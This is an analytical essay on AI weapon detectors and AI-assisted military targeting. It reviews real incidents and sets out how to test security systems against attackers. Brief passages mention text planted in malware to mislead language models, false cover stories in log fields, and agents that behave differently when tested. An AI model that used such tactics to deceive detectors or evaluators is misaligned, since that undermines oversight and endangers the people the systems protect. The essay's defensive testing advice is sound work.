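Reports of the case often say that 99% of the system's alerts are false. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributes that figure to the inspector general without qualification. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes a slightly different claim in the students' complaint, that more than 99% of alerts were false positives that didn't require a police response.

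Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. The others weren't all misidentifications, because some showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica is a false alarm about danger, even though the detector correctly recognised the shape of a gun.

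Together, the two percentages mean that of every 10,000 objects the software flags, reviewers pass about 400 on to the district, and fewer than four justify a call to the police. One of the students' lawyers put the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day, or about one per school every two weeks. Most of these evidently end without incident.

The 90% score is harder to interpret. If it was a calibrated probability, nine out of ten objects with that score should be guns. Since fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts needed the police, either scores as high as 90% are unusual or the scores are far higher than the real chance of a gun. It would not be surprising if a detector trained on many pictures of guns gave scores that were too high in places where guns are very rare. An auditor could find out which explanation is right by comparing the scores of past alerts with what the objects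 turned out to be.

### The company's reply and the lawsuit

CBS News reported that Omnilert first responded, in 2025, by saying the system had "operated as designed", because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. The school superintendent at the time said much the same. That is accurate for the software and the alert, but the whole arrangement failed at its purpose, which was to send police to real threats and not to false ones.

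The four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials in the county's circuit court on 17 November 2026. They allege unlawful stops and searches, inadequate school procedures and negligence by the company, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing them. The students want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

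Omnilert's tone had changed by then. It told WMAR-2 News that the students' experience "should not have happened" and that it was truly sorry for their fear. It also defended sending anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers, saying that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

This defence is reasonable if a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The potential harm is much greater if a cancelled alert can still bring armed police, so the right alarm threshold depends partly on procedures outside the software. The Lawyers' Committee proposes changing those procedures so that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. Anyone who wanted to override a cancellation would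 also need the agreement of the designated reviewers. The proposals come from one side of a lawsuit, but they address the step that failed.

A staffed review centre can also get the first check wrong. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* mentions a school that went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, which also relies on human reviewers, mistook a pupil's clarinet for a weapon.

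### Scanners at the doors in Baltimore City

The neighbouring city of Baltimore, which has a separate school system, screens pupils as they enter 27 high schools, using scanners from the company Evolv that cost more than $5 million. Officials told a city council committee that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert on roughly 30% of them, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all the alerts are for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and, partway through the next, had found one BB gun.

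That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or 156 per school. The county's cameras produce a tiny fraction as many, but one of their alerts led to drawn guns. An alert at a door concerns a pupil standing next to a member of staff, who can resolve it by looking in the bag. Even if that takes only 30 seconds, 4,200 checks use 35 hours of staff time every morning, and people who search 156 bags without finding anything have little reason to search the next one carefully. The likely harms are therefore wasted time and missed weapons, whereas the county's rarer alerts risked armed confrontation.

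The district's chief of staff suggested that the scanners were working as a deterrent, since they weren't finding many weapons. The scanners would also find few weapons if pupils had never brought many, or if the scanners were missing them. Only tests with concealed weapons, or a comparison with similar schools, could distinguish between these explanations.

In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners in his backpack and later attacked a classmate with it, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. The US Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it accused Evolv of advertising its detection deceptively. In a 2024 settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let schools cancel their contracts. The scanners do find some weapons, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack that led to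 his arrest in January 2025. These cases don't reveal the detection rate, because nobody knows how many weapons passed through unnoticed.

### A gun outside the cameras' view at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, walked from a restroom to the cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun detection system, which raised no alarm.

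Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun had not been visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system". The company later told Undark more precisely that there were cameras at the location, but that the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of any camera running gun detection. Omnilert added that it now recommends switching on detection for every eligible camera where feasible. It is unclear from the statement whether a camera without the software could have seen the gun.

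The weak point was therefore the choice of which places and cameras to cover. The model never received an image of the gun. A laboratory test would not reveal this weakness, because every test image shows a gun. The share of real guns that a system detects is the share that appear before an active camera multiplied by the share of those that the model recognises. Suppose 40% of guns appear before an active camera in time and the model recognises 95% of them, so the system detects 38%. A perfect model would raise that only to 40%, while covering twice as many places would raise it to 76%.

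Earlier detection helps only if people have time to act on it. When a shooter keeps a pistol hidden until he fires, even a correct alert comes at about the same time as the first shot. Futurism reported that David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, told Ars Technica he had never seen one where people lacked notification. Critics of the school's security told Undark that ordinary metal detectors would probably have found the gun at the door.

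In 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert knew its software depended on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility, but advertised "unparalleled reliability" and did not adequately disclose this dependence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* says Omnilert reportedly removed references to reliability from its website after the shooting and added a disclosure about false alerts. The student's lawyers treat the change as an implicit admission. No court has found the allegations to be true.

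### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, during the US war with Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published casualty figures differ. Outdated target data is the best-established part of the explanation. The role of AI is in dispute. Accounts from March blamed human error, while news reports in September described a Pentagon inquiry that also cited overreliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry, so outsiders can't check what it found or what evidence it used.

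The two explanations are compatible. Someone may have failed to update a record, and others may then have trusted software that drew on it. Overreliance on AI is itself a human error. But the phrase could describe several failures, each of which would need a different remedy. An officer might have accepted a recommendation without checking it, or staff might have assumed that the software had already compared the record with recent images. A model might also have misread an image, which would be a fault in the model as well as in the people who trusted it.

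Outdated data is dangerous because it can mislead a system without lowering its confidence. If a record still lists a former military building as military, a system that relies on the record can be consistent and confident but wrong. Its explanation could even be faithful, since the record was the reason for the recommendation. Checking calibration on past targets would not reveal the problem unless the test set included buildings whose use had changed. A reviewer would need to know when someone last confirmed the building's use and from what source.

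The pace of the campaign may have made such checks harder. Strikes hit 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed half an hour to confirm a building's current use, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. However, planners can prepare targets long before a war begins, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on this target.

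### Early AI-assisted strikes in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, had begun supplying image-recognition software to US forces by December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examines what happened to civilians afterwards and draws on a 2026 book about the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson.

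During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two people, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

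An accuracy test would count this detection as a success, because there was a vehicle. If the survivor's account is right, people then made the mistake of treating a vehicle near the raid as a threat. Better detection can make such mistakes more common by giving a commander more objects to judge under the same time pressure.

Maven's software also reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's main finding is that civilian harm increased when the US military introduced AI to its targeting there, and that no evidence shows AI reduced it. The second claim is more secure, because other things changed in the same period and the increase doesn't establish that the software was the cause.

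The United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president, or six a year, and 219 during Donald Trump's first four, or about 55 a year, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. Trump took office 11 months before Maven arrived. Total civilian harm would probably have increased with or without AI.

Comparing harm per strike would remove that problem, but different rules would still affect the results. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism linked civilian casualties in the four countries to the US rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept. The investigation also found especially high losses from strikes at night or in the early morning. Suppose 10% of strikes in open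 country harm civilians and 30% of those in villages do. If commanders who had struck only open country began to make half their strikes in villages, the overall rate would double from 10% to 20%, even if the software had no effect. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts, so the rules there may have mattered a great deal.

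The casualty counts are also uncertain. The US military's Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths in Somalia over the years of its operations. Airwars has recorded 103 incidents suspected of killing up to 170 civilians, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which cites the Guardian. The official count is too small to show a trend. Airwars' estimate could show one, but an apparent rise could also mean that journalists and monitors were hearing about more of the incidents.

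A much stronger comparison would be between AI-assisted strikes and other strikes carried out in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. That requires knowing which strikes used the software, and for Iraq and Syria even the number of such strikes is classified.

### What incident reports can establish

A single well-documented incident can prove that a particular failure is possible. Kenwood showed that a cancelled alert in that system could still lead to an armed response. The case also shows how the failure happened, which an error rate would not. The Baltimore Banner quoted a county councilman and former fire chief as saying that serious accidents have "multiple failure points", and the Kenwood record is detailed enough to identify several.

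Incidents are a poor guide to how often failures occur. Suppose the county had 12 false alerts a day, as the students' lawyer said, and the Kenwood incident was the only mistaken armed response in two years. The rate would then be one such response in about 8,800 false alerts. With only one event, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 350,000 to one in 1,600, and even this range assumes that no similar incident went unreported.

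Publicity also depends on the kind of mistake. The Kenwood alert became news because of the police cars and body-camera footage, while thousands of other alerts ended without public notice. Missed weapons, like missed intrusions, often go unrecorded. Successes are also hard to count, because finding a weapon at a door doesn't show that its owner would have attacked anyone. Undark reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI detection has prevented shootings in real schools. That could mean that the systems don't prevent them, or that prevention is hard to observe.

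Many accounts come from people with something at stake. In the school cases, these are plaintiffs, a company defending its product and officials defending their procedures. Accounts of the military cases depend heavily on governments that can keep their inquiries secret. Collecting incidents in a database doesn't remove these limits. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Taki Allen* page has an entry on Kenwood that is based on three reports and describes the events with words such as "reportedly". When several articles repeat one claim from a complaint, they still count as one source for it.

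Incident reports are least informative about deliberate manipulation. Investigators can find text planted in malware to mislead a language model, because it stays in the file. But if someone held an ordinary object as if it were a gun to provoke an armed response, the footage could look the same as if they had done so innocently. Investigators would have to look for evidence of intent elsewhere, such as in messages or a pattern of similar alarms.

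## How should a system be evaluated before it is trusted with security decisions?

### Why the more accurate system can cost more

Suppose an organisation must choose between two detectors. In a typical week, the chosen detector will judge 10,000 harmless cases and 10 hostile ones that attackers have disguised. A false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
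| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Miss rate under attack | 50% | 10% |
| False alarms | 50 | 300 |
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Cost of mistakes | 5,050 | 1,300 |

System A is more accurate because harmless cases make up 99.9% of the total. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so A's 250 fewer false alarms outweigh its four extra misses. But B's mistakes cost only about a quarter as much as A's. A system that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, higher than either A or B, though its mistakes would cost 10,000.

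The ranking of A and B depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as M units, A's total is 50 + 5M and B's is 300 + M, and the two are equal when M is 62.5. When M is 20, A does less harm, at 150 against 320. When M is 1,000, B does less harm as long as there is more than one hostile case for every 16,000 harmless ones.

The table compares the systems' alarm thresholds as well as the systems themselves. A might catch far more attacks at a lower threshold, so a fair test sets each system to its own cheapest threshold. Alternatively, the tester can hold one measure equal and compare the others. Anderson and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tuned three methods for classifying scientific abstracts to nearly the same expected calibration error. Accuracy was also similar, at 67–69%, but one method's set of likely subjects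 included the true subject in 70% of cases, while another's did in 83%.

### Average cost, worst case and the worst outcomes

Attackers may not turn up every week. Suppose that A misses only 5% of threats that nobody has disguised and B misses 8%. An ordinary week then costs 550 with A and 1,100 with B. If prepared attackers appear in 5 weeks out of 100, the choice depends on how the organisation summarises the results:

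| Measure over 100 weeks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly cost | 775 | 1,110 |
| Cost of the worst week | 5,050 | 1,300 |
| Average cost of the worst ten weeks | 2,800 | 1,200 |

The last measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average of the worst outcomes, here the worst 10%. For simplicity, the table uses the expected number of mistakes for every week.

Average cost is a suitable measure when losses are frequent, individually tolerable and roughly stable, such as time wasted on nuisance emails. A has the lower average cost here only while prepared attackers appear in fewer than about 13% of weeks. But attackers decide how often they appear, and once they learn that A misses half of their disguised files, they have a reason to appear more often.

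The worst case is a better guide when an attacker can choose the moment and the method, or when the organisation could not recover from a single loss. But it depends on which attacks the tester considers possible. If the tester assumes that attackers can disconnect every camera, all gun detectors look equally useless. CVaR is less sensitive to one extreme scenario and accounts for the severity of the other bad outcomes. But the worst 10% of 100 weeks is only ten weeks, so the estimate can be poor. CVaR also still relies on an assumed frequency of attack.

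In July 2026, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, measured decisions in all three ways. They studied which data to collect before choosing between options such as medical treatments, when some condition may turn out differently from expected. Their robust rule chooses the option d with the best worst-case outcome:

maximise over d the minimum of U_d(x′), where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

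Here x is the expected value of the condition, x′ is its actual value, ε is the largest difference considered and U_d is the benefit of option d.

In an artificial test with three options, the researchers varied the condition for 500 cases and recorded the average outcome, the worst outcome and the average of the worst 10%. One existing method was the most accurate when nothing varied, but its results collapsed under moderate variation. The robust method did best on all three measures under variation and was close to the leading methods when nothing varied.

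On data about arthritis patients, the robust method also did worse when ε was very large, because assuming so much variation made it choose options that were too pessimistic. A smaller ε worked better when the real variation was mild. The study did not involve security or a thinking attacker, but the same trade-off applies to a security test. Planning for an implausibly strong attacker can lead an organisation to choose a system that performs badly against the attackers it actually faces.

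### How much testing rare failures require

A test without any misses does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a miss, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss raises that limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the tester would then need about 470 trials to support the same claim.

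The ten hostile cases in a typical week of the opening example would be far too few to establish the two systems' miss rates. If B missed one of the ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%, while A's could be as low as 22% even if it missed five.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

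| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

A system that blocked all 300 test attacks could still let through nearly 1% of attacks, which would give an attacker who makes 100 attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the system would have to block about 5,800 test attacks without a failure.

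Limiting the number of attempts is therefore a defence in itself. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, reducing an attacker from 1,000 attempts to 20 cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to 2%. A limit doesn't work against attackers who have their own copy of the detector.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, but attacks often aren't. A thousand files that use the same trick provide little more information than one. If a disguise always works on 5% of malware and never on the rest, an attacker who tries it 20 times on one program still has only a 5% chance. But attackers who learn from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore count distinct methods of attack as well as attempts. A limit of 3/n covers only attacks like those in the test.

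### Common errors in security tests

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) lists ten common errors and examines 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper contained at least three of these errors. The examples below apply the list to the kinds of systems discussed so far.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Harmless apps come from one app store and malicious apps from another |
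| Inaccurate labels | The "true" answers come from analysts who had already seen the system's verdict |
| Data snooping | The training data contains information from after the test cases appeared |
| Spurious correlation | The detector recognises the app store instead of the malware |
| Biased choice of settings | The developer picks the alarm threshold that works best on the test cases |
| Inappropriate baseline | The developer never compares the system with a simple rule |
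| Inappropriate measure | The developer reports only accuracy |
| Base-rate fallacy | The developer ignores how many alarms will be false when threats are rare |
| Laboratory-only testing | Nobody tries the system on live data |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test attackers know nothing about the system |

### Testing on realistic cases

Testers should use the base rate of attacks that the system will face in use. In a test with 500 hostile and 500 harmless cases, system B would catch 450 attacks and raise 15 false alarms, so 97% of its alarms would be real. In the opening example, it catches nine attacks and raises 300 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms are real.

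Testers can measure misses on several hundred varied threats and false alarms on a long run of ordinary activity, then combine the two rates using the expected base rate of threats. A single realistic sample would contain too few threats to measure the miss rate. The ordinary activity should come from the organisation that will use the system, because many false alarms depend on its backups, software and working hours.

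Test cases should also be newer than the training data. Haque and colleagues' Android detectors missed far more malware from later years than from the years they were trained on. A random split of old data would have hidden this decline, because the test apps would have come from the same period as the training apps.

Anderson and colleagues warn that repeated testing also lets information from the test cases leak into development. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 100 threats, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. By luck, the best one will probably appear to miss only about 5%. An independent tester should therefore keep a final set of cases that the developer never sees, and use it once.

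Some conditions are too rare or expensive to record. Darling and colleagues work on detecting drones, which vary in shape, can be disguised, and can appear over forests, seas and cities in any weather. They generate artificial images, find those where their models are uncertain, produce more images like them, retrain the models and measure again. This improves coverage of conditions that are difficult for the models. It is less likely to reveal mistakes the models make with high confidence, because the search targets images where they are uncertain.

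### Testing against an attacker

Attackers in the test should know the defence, adapt to it and have at least as many attempts as a real attacker could make. The test report should state these conditions, since Kurakin and colleagues' results depended heavily on them. Testers should also try attacks relevant to the system's role. For example, a triage system needs tests with false cover stories in log fields, and a gun detector needs tests with partly hidden weapons and harmless objects held like guns.

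*AI Forge*, a 2026 research agenda from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and two civilian partners, says that results on today's fixed benchmarks don't credibly predict how AI agents will perform in practice. Capable agents may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. DARPA wants methods for estimating the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, and tests that deliberately disrupt an agent's surroundings.

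Darling and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for robustness, ordered from weakest to strongest as informal tests, documented scenarios, systematic measurement, statistical guarantees and mathematical proof. The order is useful but can mislead when there is an attacker. They give conformal prediction as an example of a statistical guarantee, but its ordinary guarantee fails if someone alters the new cases. A careful adaptive test could then be better evidence, even though it ranks one level lower.

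Testers should measure calibration separately on attacked cases, because a few such cases will hardly affect an overall average. Li and colleagues' decision models were well calibrated on clean pages but, on average, badly calibrated on pages with false comments. The test should also include attacks that change a model's confidence but not its verdict. The most directly useful figure is the number of wrong verdicts given with enough confidence to skip human review.

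Testers should also check that explanations are faithful, for example by removing the evidence an explanation cites to see whether the verdict changes. DARPA warns that automated explanations can be fluent but unfaithful and lead users to trust a system too much. Testers should therefore give reviewers wrong verdicts with the system's explanations and count how many errors they catch.

### Testing people and system together

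An organisation relies on the combined decisions of its staff and software, so it should test staff alone, the system alone, and both together on the same kinds of cases. Comparing the combined results with those of staff alone shows whether the system helps, and comparing them with those of the system alone shows whether human review helps. The trial should match the usual workload and time pressure, and last long enough for people to develop habits. It also needs planted attacks among the cases the system has cleared.

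NSCAI, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, noted that the performance of such teams remains hard to measure and recommended continuous experiments with the people who will use the system. The test should run through to the final action. At Kenwood High School, reviewers correctly cancelled an alert but armed police still came, so the case would have passed a test that ended with the reviewers' decision.

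The last stage before deployment is a shadow trial, in which the system judges live cases but its verdicts have no effect. Staff can investigate a random sample of the cases it would have cleared, including some where it was very confident. They should reach their own conclusions before they see the system's answer, so that they don't accept its mistakes as correct.

### Which results should decide the outcome

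An organisation should set its limits before the test, while nobody has a reason to defend a disappointing result. The right limits depend on the potential losses, but for almost any use, a system should not be deployed if its expected losses at plausible attack rates exceed those of the existing process or a simple rule. It should also not be deployed if a repeatable attack causes serious misses that no independent check would catch. If the tests are too small to show that mistaken actions are acceptably rare, the system should not trigger irreversible action on its own.

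A system can be used for advice on weaker evidence than it would need to make decisions. Suppose it finds many attacks that staff overlook, but planted text can make it highly confident in a wrong "benign" verdict. It could add alerts to the queue or move them up, but it should not close alerts or move them down. Ranking alerts is only advice, but moving one down has the same effect as closing it if staff never reach the bottom of the queue.

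Operators should suspend the affected function immediately after some events. If a real attacker finds a method that others can copy, the system's past miss rate no longer applies. Changing the model, data source or instructions also weakens the earlier evidence, so the new version should go back to a shadow trial.

An organisation needs a numerical threshold for withdrawing a system whose performance declines gradually. If it approved a miss rate of 10% and plants 50 test attacks a month, it should expect about five misses a month. At that rate, ten or more misses will occur in only about 2.5% of months, so that result is a reasonable signal to withdraw the system and investigate. With monthly checks, a system that still misses 10% of attacks would be withdrawn unnecessarily about once every three and a half years. Withdrawal is practical only if staff can still do the work without the system,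 so they need regular practice.

Anderson and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system's predicted probabilities for changes and reassessing its calibration. When a supplier gives customers access only to the outputs, the customers have to do this without inspecting the system's internals.

### What official rules ask for

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Suppliers must state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Systems that keep learning need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

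The article covers several of the right subjects but sets no numbers. It does not specify how strong the test attacker should be or how to weigh a miss against a false alarm. The supplier of system A could advertise 99.5% accuracy, although a regulator might object that accuracy isn't the relevant measure. The law leaves it to the Commission to encourage suitable benchmarks and measurement methods. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate protection in proportion to the risk.

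These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. It adds that the new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

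A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is generally subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Until then, a police force could rely on an older system that has never met the new requirements.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover software made only for choosing military targets. However, Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that a system must comply if police also use it for law enforcement. The article predicts disputes over where national security ends and public security begins, because EU law defines them in similar terms. It suggests that suppliers serving both markets may need two versions,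 though they could also sell the compliant one to both.

US defence policy relies heavily on human responsibility. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what is appropriate. The directive was still in effect in May 2026, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN). The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI can contribute to them.

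A former military lawyer told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output behind the strike. Test results recorded before deployment would help answer this. A statement that a person approved the strike would not help, because it doesn't show what that person knew about the system's reliability.

In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders tests of security and reliability. It also orders an update of the weapons directive within 90 days and a review every year, so the directive's wording may have changed since.

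NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The guidance describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Currently, people initiate the actions. The guidance says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Even with a human involved, the change would require testers to measure whether a person can notice and stop a wrong action in time, which is a different task from deciding whether to approve an action.

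The US standards institute NIST publishes a framework of qualities that AI should have, including reliability, safety, security, explainability and fairness. Darling and colleagues point out that turning these qualities into measurable, auditable criteria remains an open problem, and that nobody has settled how much testing is enough. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, described earlier, helps testers specify an attacker but does not set a pass mark. DARPA's agenda, in which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a partner, lists benchmarks credible enough for high-stakes certification as a research goal. Official bodies in both Europe and the United States are therefore asking for robustness before there is an agreed way to measure it.

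### The case against strict criteria

Testing takes time, and threats continue in the meantime. According to the revised targeting guidance, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some earlier restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a Pentagon memo that aims to reform lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons. A base waiting for such a weapon remains exposed to drones its current defences can't stop.

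Evaluators can include the cost of delay in the same calculation as the cost of mistakes. Suppose the organisation in the opening example relies on staff who raise false alarms on 0.2% of harmless cases and miss 40% of attacks. Their mistakes cost 4,020 a week, compared with 1,300 for system B. Ten more weeks of testing would cost 27,200 in mistakes that B would have avoided.

Suppose also that B has a 5% chance of having a hidden flaw, which the extra tests would certainly find. If the flaw would cause 200,000 in damage before anyone noticed, the expected loss from deploying now is 10,000, and the organisation should deploy B now. If the damage would be 1,000,000, the expected loss is 50,000, and the organisation should finish the tests first. A fixed rule, whether to always test more or always deploy quickly, would give the wrong answer in one of these cases.

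Limited use can reduce the harm caused by waiting. While testing continues, B could add alarms to those the staff raise, but not clear anything. This would prevent some misses immediately and provide evidence of how B performs on live cases. The staff would have to handle about 300 extra false alarms a week, so this works only if they have the time.

The existing human process should also have to pass the test. NSCAI recommended setting standards for machine performance relative to human performance, which requires measuring both. Rejecting a detector that misses 10% of attacks makes no sense if the staff would miss 40% and nothing better is available. The detector and the staff should face the same cases, time limits and attackers, since people also fall for false cover stories.

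Performing better than staff on average is not always enough to justify trusting a system. If 100 organisations use the same detector, one disguise that fools it may get an attacker past all of them in a day, whereas 100 separate teams of analysts would probably not all make the same mistake. The comparison with staff should therefore include the damage from a failure that affects every user at once, which a trial in a single organisation cannot measure.
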